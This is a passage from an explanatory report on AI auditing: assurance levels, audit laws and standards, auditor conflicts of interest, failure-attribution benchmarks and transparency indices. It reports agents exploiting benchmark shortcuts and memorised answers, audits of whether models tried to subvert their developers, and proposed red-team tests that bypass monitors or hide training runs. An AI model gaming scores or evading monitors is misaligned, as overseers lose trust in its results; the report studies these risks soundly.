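Audits A and B receive the same rank, whether the rank is the lowest of their four scores or the average. The auditors in A may have run out of time before they found a fault, while those in B may have found one and played it down to keep a client. Publishing all four scores would let a reader see which of these to worry about. The proposal describes its levels as preliminary sketches. It also calls for audit reports to state their scope, exclusions and limitations as well as their level, and these details would provide some of the same information.

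Anthropic's scale has three tiers, based on access and the right to publish. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the upper two tiers can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly. The AALs do not grade publication rights, although an auditor whose client can block unfavorable findings will produce misleadingly favorable reports.

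The strength of the evidence can also vary within one audit. Apollo will examine four claims at OpenAI, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions and that the models have not tried to do so in internal use. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A finding based on OpenAI's confirmation relies on the company's word, as at AAL-1, while another in the same report might rely on months of direct tests. Giving each claim its own level would be more informative.

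Even a high level of assurance does not show which rules the auditor applied. The proposal acknowledges that frontier AI lacks accepted and sufficiently detailed audit criteria. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, considers this the real gap, because a framework exists but auditors still need the right content for it.

### Whether higher levels find more faults

No published experiment appears to show that audits at higher levels find more faults. The proposal bases its claims about what each level can detect on the access that level provides. This works well for predicting what an audit will miss, because auditors who never see the computing records cannot notice a discrepancy in them. It is less reliable for predicting what an audit will find, since some extra tools in AuditBench made the investigating agent less successful.

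Larger audits may also be harder to do well. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Stanford researcher Anka Reuel explains that widening an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to several agents, adds sources of variation to the result. Higher AALs widen the scope in this way. Auditors also need time to read what they receive. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer, since they would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. An AAL-3 audit could therefore find more faults than an AAL-1 audit but a smaller share of the faults within its scope.

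The proposal's main safeguard against auditors' errors is having other auditors check their work. An oversight body could ask a second team to repeat an audit with the same access, and AAL-4 requires several independently selected teams. This protects against a dishonest or careless team, but it helps less if all the teams use similar methods.

### When a conclusion expires

An audit describes a system at a particular time, but developers change their systems constantly. Suppose a company has a 5 per cent chance of making an important change each week. The chance that it makes none in twelve weeks is 0.95¹², or 54 per cent, so an AAL-2 audit that took three months would have about a 46 per cent chance of describing an outdated system on the day it appeared. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are also evolving faster than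 the methods for evaluating them.

The proposal would tie every conclusion to specific conditions, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers access the system. If one of these changed significantly, the certificate would automatically lapse or drop to a lower level until an auditor had reviewed the change. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, once or twice a year. A training run, release or incident would trigger a separate review, and software would monitor the system's behaviour continuously.

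Automatic expiry works only if someone notices the change. AAL-1 includes no continuous monitoring, so the auditor would depend on the company to report its changes. According to the proposal, experts also have not agreed on how large a change must be to require a new audit. The certificate would rarely be valid if every adjustment to a filter cancelled it, but a high threshold would let many small changes add up to a different system without a new audit.

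A claim that monitors would detect a model's attempt at sabotage can become false with the next model, but a true claim about the past stays true. If a company carried out no undisclosed training run in 2026, that will still be true in 2030, although new evidence might show that the auditor was wrong.

### A calibration study

Researchers could test whether higher levels provide more assurance by running audits on simulated companies. Each company would have a few models, a small computing cluster, logs, safety documents and people playing its staff. The researchers would plant faults such as an unapproved release, a test result chosen from twenty attempts or a model that differs from the one under audit. They would leave other areas fault-free to measure false alarms, and randomly assign audit teams to AAL-1 or AAL-2.

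Each team would state a probability for each possible fault. If the teams are well calibrated, about 90 per cent of the faults they rate as 90 per cent likely will be real. Two teams at the same level of assurance should also reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and the proposal suggests using this agreement as a measure of audit quality.

Such a study would be expensive. If AAL-1 audits detect 40 per cent of faults and AAL-2 audits detect 60 per cent, researchers need about 100 faults at each level for an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With ten faults in each simulated company, that means ten audits at each level, which would cost at least $13 million at the estimated prices. Faults in the same company are not independent, so the study would need more audits than this. Simulated companies may be easier to audit than real ones, because they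 have fewer systems and shorter histories.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits last too long for this design, but researchers could test their components separately. The proposal recommends that independent teams try to fake attestations, bypass monitors and build systems the auditors do not know about. To test the claim about training runs, one team could try to hide runs of different sizes on a monitored cluster while another looked for them. The results would show how large a run has to be for the auditors to find it reliably.

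## Standards and laws for AI auditors

No law or published standard yet requires an AI audit to carry an assurance level. Existing ones cover how a company manages its AI, whether a certifier is competent, whether a product meets legal requirements, and whether a developer keeps its safety promises. None sets a general limit on how often a model may fail or specifies what share of faults an auditor must find.

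### Management systems and their certifiers

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation controls its use of AI. An auditor checks, for example, whether the organisation has assessed the risks of its systems, made someone responsible for them and corrected the problems it found. The organisation chooses its own risk criteria, and the standard contains no maximum failure rate.

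The company in the email case might have a written procedure for changing its filter, a register of past changes and a yearly review of both, all of which would count towards a certificate. An auditor would object on learning that a manager had switched off the filter without following the procedure, but would not normally measure how many confidential emails get through when the filter is on.

Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, to decide whether a firm is competent to audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001. According to City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world’s first global standard*, hundreds of UK firms were offering AI assurance, and many of these services came from AI developers. The British Standards Institution (BSI) warned of a "wild west" in which the rigour of assessments could vary radically. BSI sells certification, so it benefits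 when customers distrust unaccredited rivals, but the standard does give customers a way to exclude incompetent certifiers. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit still assesses how a company manages AI and does not test the model itself.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance on some of the same topics. It does not set a pass mark either.

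### Product conformity in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must show that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, logging and human oversight. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, the provider carries out this conformity assessment itself, without an independent audit. AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, goes to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

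Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and makes the provider declare the level it achieves. If the provider of a hiring tool declares 90 per cent accuracy, an assessor can check that figure, but the Act does not specify whether 90 per cent is appropriate.

Harmonised standards, such as the European draft on logging, are meant to make these requirements more precise, but they are unfinished. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

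The Act treats general-purpose models separately. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and impose fines. Outside an investigation, the developer chooses the evaluator. NPR notes that the Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it.

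### Audits of a developer's safety promises

An Illinois law called SB 315 will require annual audits of frontier AI developers from 2028. The auditor checks each company against its own safety framework, so the standard depends on what the company has promised. For example, if one developer promised to run 500 tests for dangerous cyber abilities before each release but ran only 480, the auditor would have to report a breach. If another promised "appropriate" testing and ran ten tests, the auditor might find no breach. Such a law makes companies more likely to keep the promises they have made, but it also gives them a reason to promise less.

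The White House accord of 29 September 2026 asks for audits of a company's controls. National Law Review describes its four layers:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended;
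- an independent committee of the board that oversees the reports of both and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

A control can work as intended and still be too weak, like a filter that reliably blocks account numbers written in digits but not those spelled out in words. The accord is voluntary and does not require companies to publish the audit reports, so the public may have to rely on what the companies say about the results. Its signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

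### California's two laws

California regulates AI auditors through two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Despite that headline, neither law requires a company to undergo an audit. A separate law, SB 1119, requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

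AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and, from 2029, bans anyone not on it from selling or conducting a "covered" audit. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A voluntary test of whether a model can plan a cyberattack might fall outside this definition.

Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* sets out the main duties of registered auditors. They may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible for its subject at the audited company. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Each report must state the audit's scope, results and limitations, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. However, the law requires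 the auditor to give the report to the audited company, which may be the only reader.

One independence rule became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), earlier drafts barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bans seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job only while the auditor is taking part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the company afterward still has a reason to please it.

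SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, the independent verification organisation (IVO). To become one, an auditor must convince the state's Government Operations Agency that it has expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the law, each applicant proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency will consider existing standards when it judges applicants, but the law does not require it to adopt a common test. Two IVOs could therefore test the same model in different ways, reach opposite conclusions and both keep their status.

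An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Assembly analysis, included a state standards and safety commission and allowed audits to check a system against an "advanced safety standard". Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and the provisions for the state to develop minimum and advanced standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed these changes but still considered a state framework for IVOs premature.

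SB 813 also requires the agency, as far as practicable, to accept audits that companies have already commissioned for similar purposes, if they meet its requirements. Mondaq's account of the framework suggests that audits under ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's framework could count after a gap analysis. That would save money, but much depends on how strictly the agency defines a gap, since a management audit may not test the model at all.

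Companies may want an audit because it could help them in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Lawyers do not yet know how much protection this offers. If courts give audits much weight, companies will have a reason to buy them, but also a reason to look for auditors who are unlikely to find problems.

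### The November recommendations

Shortly after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the agency to carry them out faster and to work with outside experts on stronger ones. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in November. Its central proposal is that the state should set baseline standards and companies should undergo independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

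Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that they would have sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings. Requiring unredacted findings would be a large change, because companies can currently remove evidence from a report before anyone outside sees it. The public might still see only a redacted version, but a regulator could check whether the omissions were justified.

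Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) adds that the state could revoke the licences of verifiers who lacked independence or expertise. The report also recommends that California consider assigning evaluations itself, so companies would no longer choose their auditors.

Newsom's AI safety recommendations are not law. The next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Even if the legislature adopts all the recommendations, someone will have to write the standards and decide what result counts as a pass for a model.

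The duties already enacted will take effect over about the next two years. The table uses the earlier California dates from the governor's order, reported in Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

| Date | Place | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2027 | California | The agency must publish its requirements and criteria for IVOs |
| 1 December 2027 | California | The agency must complete key work on the auditor registry |
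| 2 December 2027 | EU | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| 2028 | Illinois | Annual audits of frontier developers begin |
| 2 August 2028 | EU | Duties begin for AI in regulated products |
| 1 January 2029 | California | The ban on covered audits by unregistered auditors begins |

### Conditions set by evaluators

Until these duties apply, evaluators in the United States mostly work on terms they negotiate with the developer. Several organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum operating conditions for evaluations. It includes questions about the circumstances of an evaluation and the evaluator's conflicts of interest.

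AEF-1 advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. According to a disclosure under the standard, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the company's Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and received only four. Following the standard did not give SecureBio more time, but the disclosure lets readers of its results know how little it had. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

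Embedding evaluators inside a company gives them more time and lets them see more than the finished model. The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI, under which groups such as METR and Apollo Research work with internal systems or staff, are voluntary and differ in access and publication rights. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter that suggests common terms. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, they want companies to:

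- rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control;
- choose evaluators who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest;
- admit several groups, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to the letter's standard of access, despite the redactions in METR's public report. On conflicts of interest, NPR found that the press releases about Accenture's evaluation work at Anthropic did not address the two firms' existing business ties.

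### Why auditors may go easy on developers

A developer can influence an evaluator without paying it. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it has disclosed that free computing and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. A METR employee told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to keep developers willing to work with them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, has heard the same from other evaluators and wonders what they leave out of their reports to be invited back.

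Personal ties add to the difficulty. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with such staff. The field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, expects that anyone with enough expertise will probably have met the people they assess. A rule that excluded everyone with such ties might leave too few competent auditors.

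Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigned for independent verification organizations (IVOs), proposed that government set safety outcomes and license private verifiers, from whom developers could then choose. Developers that took part would gain some protection from liability. Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a verifier that demanded more than the legal minimum would lose business to one that did not. Developers want quick, cheap audits, and some of their customers would prefer new features to stricter tests.

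Scholl's precedent is the credit ratings market before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks packaged loans together and paid agencies to rate the packages. If an employee of one agency refused to give a package the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. A strict agency lost business immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings would come years later, if at all, and would not threaten the agency's survival. Scholl also mentions the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who paid a fine of $745,000, less than the estimated price of a single AAL-2 audit.

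The comparison has limits. A bad loan may take years to default, while some failures of AI agents are discovered within days, so a careless AI auditor might be exposed sooner. A scandal can also ruin an accounting firm, and Scholl acknowledges that customers abandoned Arthur Andersen after its client Enron collapsed. The evidence that AI auditors already soften their findings is anecdotal, and SecureBio's experience shows that a developer had power over the timetable, not that a report was dishonest. But Scholl's argument requires only that the client can go elsewhere and that outsiders cannot easily judge an audit's quality. Both remain true under California's laws, and SB 813 lacks even the outcome standards that Fathom wanted.

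Choice can mislead the public even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has a probability *d* of finding a serious fault, and a company privately commissions *n* audits and publishes only a clean one. If the auditors miss faults independently, the chance that the company gets at least one clean report for a faulty model is

1 − *d*ⁿ

An audit with a detection rate of 58 per cent gives a faulty model a clean report 42 per cent of the time. If the company can choose from three audits, the chance that at least one report is clean rises to 80 per cent. AB 1405's rule on keeping reports would help an investigator find the unfavourable ones later, but a customer would not know that they existed. A public register that listed each audit when a company commissioned it would show which reports were missing.

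### Licensing, assignment and other payers

SB 813 addresses the most direct conflict of interest by banning payments that depend on the result of an assessment. It allows a company to pay an IVO market rates and does not stop the company from choosing another IVO the next year. It requires IVOs to manage financial conflicts, and the agency must develop procedures for suspending those whose conflicts impair their independence. Keeping IVOs independent therefore depends heavily on the threat of losing a licence.

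How well that threat works depends partly on how many clients an auditor has. Take an auditor with *k* clients who all pay the same fee. If it reports a serious fault honestly, it loses one client. If it hides the fault, an overseer discovers this with probability *q* and revokes its licence, which costs it all *k* clients. Looking only at fees, honesty pays when

*q* > 1/*k*

A 2 per cent chance of discovery would be enough to deter an auditor with 50 clients from misconduct. For an auditor that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord, the chance would need to be about 17 per cent, and an auditor with a single client would have no other clients to lose. Reputation and conscience also matter, but the calculation suggests that licensing needs closer supervision in frontier AI than in a field with thousands of clients.

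If the state assigned auditors, a developer could no longer threaten to hire a more lenient one. Scholl notes that reformers discussed mandatory random assignment for credit ratings, but objects that it would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve AI testing. This is a serious drawback if every auditor receives the same amount of work regardless of quality. An agency could preserve some competition by giving more assignments to auditors who find more seeded faults without raising more false alarms, so that they compete on accuracy, which is closer to what the public wants from them.

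Another option is to change who pays auditors. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, proposes that companies and governments fund a common pool for evaluators. No single developer could then cut off an auditor's fees. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. California's experts have suggested funding CalCompute, a public computing service, with a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors. A similar surcharge could fund the audits themselves.

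Pooled money would not remove the pressure that METR describes, because METR depends on developers for access, not fees. Removing that pressure would require a law that guarantees access and sets a minimum period for the work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, similarly argues that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. He told NPR that the companies currently "have all the bargaining power".

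Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law, and that assessors may then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan also worries about empty audits, but believes that strong legal requirements would prevent them. Both may be right, depending on the law. If the law only requires an audit, a company can hire the least demanding auditor it can find. This is harder if the law also specifies the tests and how much access and time the auditor gets. Siegel-Singh would also have evaluators share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality of their work.

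## Why the metrics are disputed

Under SB 813, auditors will propose their own metrics, but researchers disagree about who counts as the cause of a failure, what familiar metrics such as refusal rate should cover, and how to weight each part of a scorecard. Better data would settle some of these disputes, but others depend on what people want to use a metric for.

### Who caused the failure

Failure attribution means working out, from the record of a failed run, which agent was at fault and at which step. A record with perfect attribution completeness shows everyone in the chain behind an action, but not which of them made the mistake. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that an early error, such as an invented fact, can spread through later exchanges between agents, making its origin hard to find.

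Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs, has one correct answer for each run. It scores tools by their step accuracy:

step accuracy = runs in which the tool names the labelled step / all runs

Agent accuracy works the same way. Language models' step accuracy on Who&When was close to that of random guessing.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) questions whether every failure has a single cause. For its benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently examined 289 logs and marked every step they considered a cause of the failure, without guidance on which kinds of step to blame. Of the marked steps, all three experts marked only 16.2 per cent, two marked 27.8 per cent, and only one expert marked each of the other 56.1 per cent. Pairs of experts disagreed in up to about 60 per cent of cases.

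A tool tested on MP-Bench therefore produces a ranked list of steps instead of one answer. Its score is the normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a measure that search engine researchers use. If *g*ᵢ is the share of experts who blamed the step in position *i* of the list, then in its simplest form

DCG = *g*₁/log₂ 2 + *g*₂/log₂ 3 + *g*₃/log₂ 4 + …

nDCG = DCG of the tool's list / DCG of the best possible list

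The logarithms give less credit to steps further down the list.

Suppose several agents share the work in the email case. At step 2, one agent copies an account number into a draft. At step 4, a second agent assigned to check drafts approves it. At step 6, a third agent sends the email without noticing the number. Two experts blame step 2, two blame step 4 and one blames step 6. A benchmark that allows only one answer per run lists step 4 as the cause.

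Tool A lists steps 4, 7 and 8, and Tool B lists steps 2, 4 and 6. If only the first choice counts, Tool A is right and Tool B is wrong. Under nDCG, the best possible list scores 2/3 + (2/3)/1.585 + (1/3)/2, or about 1.25. Tool B's list matches that score, so its nDCG is 1. Tool A's list scores only 2/3, so its nDCG is 0.53.

One weakness of nDCG is that it does not penalize false blame at the end of a list. If Tool B added the other five steps of an eight-step run to its list, it would blame every step and still score 1. The formal definition of accountability, by contrast, almost never allows a judge to blame an innocent party.

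A model's rank also depends on the exact version of the formula. On MP-Bench's longer logs, o3-mini came second of six models when the score covered only the top five steps and gave extra weight to those with the most agreement. It fell to fifth when the score covered the whole list and weighted steps in proportion to agreement, while GPT-5.1 rose from fifth to second.

According to In and colleagues, the earlier near-random results came from the single-culprit assumption, not from a lack of ability in the models. Their best model on the longer logs, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.44, while random lists scored 0.13. But they also used different logs and newer models, and combined three attempts by each model, so their main results do not isolate the effect of the assumption. Scoring the same answers under both rules would be a better test.

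Missing evidence may explain some of the low scores. Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that developers cannot reliably identify the cause from such logs in at least 21 per cent of Who&When's cases. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with full inputs, outputs and tool logs, as well as working copies of the systems. An automated investigator named the right step in 30 per cent of runs with all this information, compared with 17 per cent with outputs alone. Its accuracy in naming the right agent was 66 per cent with all the information and 54 per cent with outputs alone. Re-running the system from suspected steps raised step accuracy to 33 per cent.

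TraceElephant keeps the single-culprit rule and shows that fuller records can nearly double step accuracy under it. Even so, the investigator named the wrong step in two thirds of runs.

TraceElephant's experts followed a definition of the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. An error is not decisive if a later agent has the job of catching it, so in the email case the blame falls on the agent that approved the draft. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the experts' first answers scored 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. These figures are not directly comparable with MP-Bench's, but they suggest that a shared definition removes some of the disagreement. Some disagreement may also come from oversights. An expert who misses a mistake in a 33-step log produces the same data as one who sees it and thinks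 it harmless.

A definition like this one rests on a choice about who was responsible for catching an error. Under another definition, the blame could fall on whoever erred first. Developers repairing the system may prefer a list of every plausible cause, but a regulator deciding who must answer for the email needs a rule, preferably one that everyone knew before the incident.

### One name for different quantities

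Metrics with the same name can also measure different things. Solanke's catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks shows this for some of the most familiar names, including accuracy, safety score and attack success rate. Refusal rate belongs to a family of metrics with four different aims:

- refusing harmful requests;
- not refusing harmless ones;
- declining to answer when uncertain;
- following professional ethics, in a medical benchmark.

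A refusal rate is ambiguous unless it specifies whether the requests were harmful or harmless. A chatbot that refuses everything has a refusal rate of 100 per cent on both, which is the best possible result for harmful requests and the worst for harmless ones. Attack success rates also differ in what they measure. Some count every successful attack, some count each type of attack once, and others grade how serious the result was.

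The NESSiE benchmark shows how much the choice of metric can matter. It pairs a task in which the model must withhold information with one in which it must provide it, and a model passes the joint test only if it does both. Suppose a model handles each kind of task correctly in 80 per cent of pairs. It could pass as few as 60 per cent of joint tests, if its failures all fall in different pairs, or as many as 80 per cent, if they fall in the same pairs, so its joint score cannot be calculated from the two separate scores.

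Benchmarks can also give several names to nearly the same measurement. A company that reports three scores from one set of runs appears to have three pieces of evidence, but an error in those runs could affect all of them. Solanke proposes that every benchmark publish a register of its metrics, stating what each one covers, who or what judges the answers, and how it combines the results. This would prevent false comparisons, though people would still disagree about which refusal rate matters most. The catalogue documents many conflicts but does not count them systematically, so their frequency is unknown.

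Counts of real incidents have the same problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives figures from two sources. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review each submission, recorded 362 incidents in 2025. The OECD's monitor, which automatically collects news reports in several languages, recorded 435 in January 2026 alone. Its six-month average was 326 a month, about eleven times the database's monthly average for 2025. A law that required companies to "reduce AI incidents" would need to specify which count to use.

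### Scores that measure something else

A clearly defined metric can still lack construct validity. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which automatic tests check whether a model's solution works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems and reported that at least 82 of them (59.4 per cent) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

OpenAI had selected problems that models often failed, so the percentage does not apply to the whole set. But 82 problems are 16.4 per cent of 500, so a programmer who solved everything correctly could score as little as 83.6 per cent. A model that remembered the reference solutions from its training could score higher, because those solutions pass the tests. A higher score at the top of the scale might therefore reflect memory rather than programming ability.

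Other flaws make scores too high, as *TestJack* showed for programming benchmarks. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, looked for shortcuts in 2,385 runs on 15 agent benchmarks. One task was to design a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. An agent reproduced a published design of the best known size, with no sign of having searched for one, and received full marks. Its score was therefore not evidence that it could discover a good design itself.

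Shao and colleagues measure the inflation of a score as

*G* = *S*_exploit − *S*_intended

where the first score uses the shortcut and the second comes from the same task without it. In the cases that allowed such a comparison, *G* ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. They look for evidence that the shortcut existed, that the agent used it and that the grader gave credit for the result. This distinguishes an agent that opened a forbidden file from one whose score depended on the file. A language model makes the initial judgement, and the researchers' procedure checks it against the records, so some errors may remain.

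Benchmarks for auditors are vulnerable to shortcuts too. An auditing agent that had memorised AuditBench's published list of 14 faults could use its ten guesses on faults picked at random from the list and succeed 71 per cent of the time, more often than an agent using the best real tool. A fair retest would need faults the agent had never read about.

### How scorecards rank companies

Scorecards combine many measures into one number. The best known in AI is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford and other universities first published in 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Seven companies submitted their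 own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six.

Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed in 89.4 per cent of cases. Companies could then correct or add to their disclosures, which raised the average score by 9.71 points and AI21 Labs' score by 19. The scores therefore partly reflect how much effort a company put into answering the researchers.

The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and AI21 Labs scored 66. DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba scored 26, and Midjourney and xAI tied for last at 14. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

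The 2024 average was 58, and Stanford HAI's AI Index concludes from the fall that companies became less transparent. Some did. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. But Wan and colleagues also made several indicators stricter, introduced 55 new ones and left only nine unchanged. They also added four companies, all with below-average scores. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49. The two averages alone cannot show how much of the fall came from companies' behaviour and how much from the new questions and companies.

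### How weights change the order

When every indicator is worth one point, topics with more indicators get more weight. The index has twelve indicators on how companies acquire data and three in a category called accountability, so data acquisition counts four times as much.

The table shows two invented companies, Alder and Birch. Alder says a lot about its data and computing, while Birch says more about how people use its model. To change the weight of one part, an analyst multiplies the new weight by the share of that part's points that the company earned.

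| | Inputs (of 34) | Model (of 30) | Use (of 36) | Total with index weights | Total with weights 32–30–38 | Total with weights 20–30–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 27 | 15 | 7 | **49.0** | 47.8 | 40.6 |
| Birch | 7 | 15 | 25 | 47.0 | **48.0** | **53.8** |

Moving just two percentage points of weight from inputs to use puts Birch ahead. A novelist who wants to know whether a company trained a model on her books might reasonably prefer the original weights, while a hospital choosing a chatbot might prefer the adjusted ones.

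Real companies differ in the same way. DeepSeek earned 44 per cent of the points for disclosing its use of computing and none for monitoring its model after release. OpenAI earned none for computing and 71 per cent for monitoring.

Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters* presents an index with quite different weights. The AI Pluralism Index measures how much the people affected by AI can influence it. It gives participation, inclusion, transparency and accountability 25 per cent each. A company's position can therefore depend on which index a reader consults.

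Scores also depend on how missing evidence is treated. Mushkani calculates one score that counts each unknown indicator as zero, one that leaves unknowns out and one that counts them as full marks. In a pilot that left unknowns out, OpenAI scored 0.32 with evidence on about 40 per cent of indicators, and Anthropic scored 0.20 with evidence on about 28 per cent. If the evidence were spread evenly over the four parts, OpenAI's score could lie anywhere from 0.13 to 0.73 and Anthropic's from 0.06 to 0.78, so the evidence does not settle which company is ahead. Leaving unknowns out also benefits a company that publishes only flattering documents, which is one reason for buyers to use the score that counts unknowns as zero.

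### Whether disclosure measures accountability

Wan and colleagues describe their index as a measure of transparency. They consider transparency necessary for corporate governance and for reducing harm, which is a weaker claim than saying that a transparent company is accountable. For the first edition, Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* similarly argued that a lack of transparency makes it harder for consumers to seek redress. This is plausible, since people can hardly seek redress for a problem they don't know about.

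Disclosure is a poor measure of accountability because it does not show that any forum has power over the company. Even the index's three accountability indicators measure what a company discloses about pre-release review bodies, whistleblower protection and commitments to governments. A company could earn all three points even if its review board has never delayed a release.

The index also gives credit for statements that outsiders cannot check. IBM reported that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. Wan and colleagues welcomed the disclosure because such costs are very hard to estimate from outside, but that also means readers have to trust IBM's figure. A company can also earn points by disclosing that it lacks certain information, if it names the supplier that has it.

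Companies can disclose test results without making them verifiable. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their models' abilities, but only two supplied the code and prompts that others would need to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so outsiders could not rule out that some of the scores reflected memorized answers.

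Mushkani's index comes somewhat closer to measuring accountability. It gives more credit to an independent audit with published findings and repair deadlines than to a company's own assurance, and no credit to a redress channel that is no different from ordinary customer support. But it counts only public documents, so a confidential review like METR's at Anthropic would get credit only for the parts METR could publish, even if the unpublished parts led Anthropic to change its plans.

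### One score or several

The main argument for a composite score is that people notice it. Journalists can report a ranking, and a company's directors may ask why a competitor did better. The index's history offers some evidence for this. In 2024, every company that had also been in the first edition published new information. By 2025, eight of the 13 companies were disclosing how they protect their model weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues attribute some of these disclosures to the index. A profile of separate measures puts less pressure on companies, because each can advertise its best result. OpenAI, for example, could quote its 71 per cent for monitoring, and DeepSeek its 44 per cent for computing.

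But the pressure has limits. Stanford CRFM reports that 30 per cent of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports in 2025, down from 74 per cent the year before. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* attributes the pattern of scores mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, not to industry-wide incentives.

The argument for reporting a profile of separate scores is that a single total can hide changes in individual qualities. Stanford HAI's AI Index cites studies in which training methods that improved one quality, such as privacy or safety, consistently made others worse. A composite score could rise after such training even if the quality a buyer needed had declined. The AI Index adds that no framework exists for deciding between these qualities, so researchers have no basis for choosing the weights in a composite.

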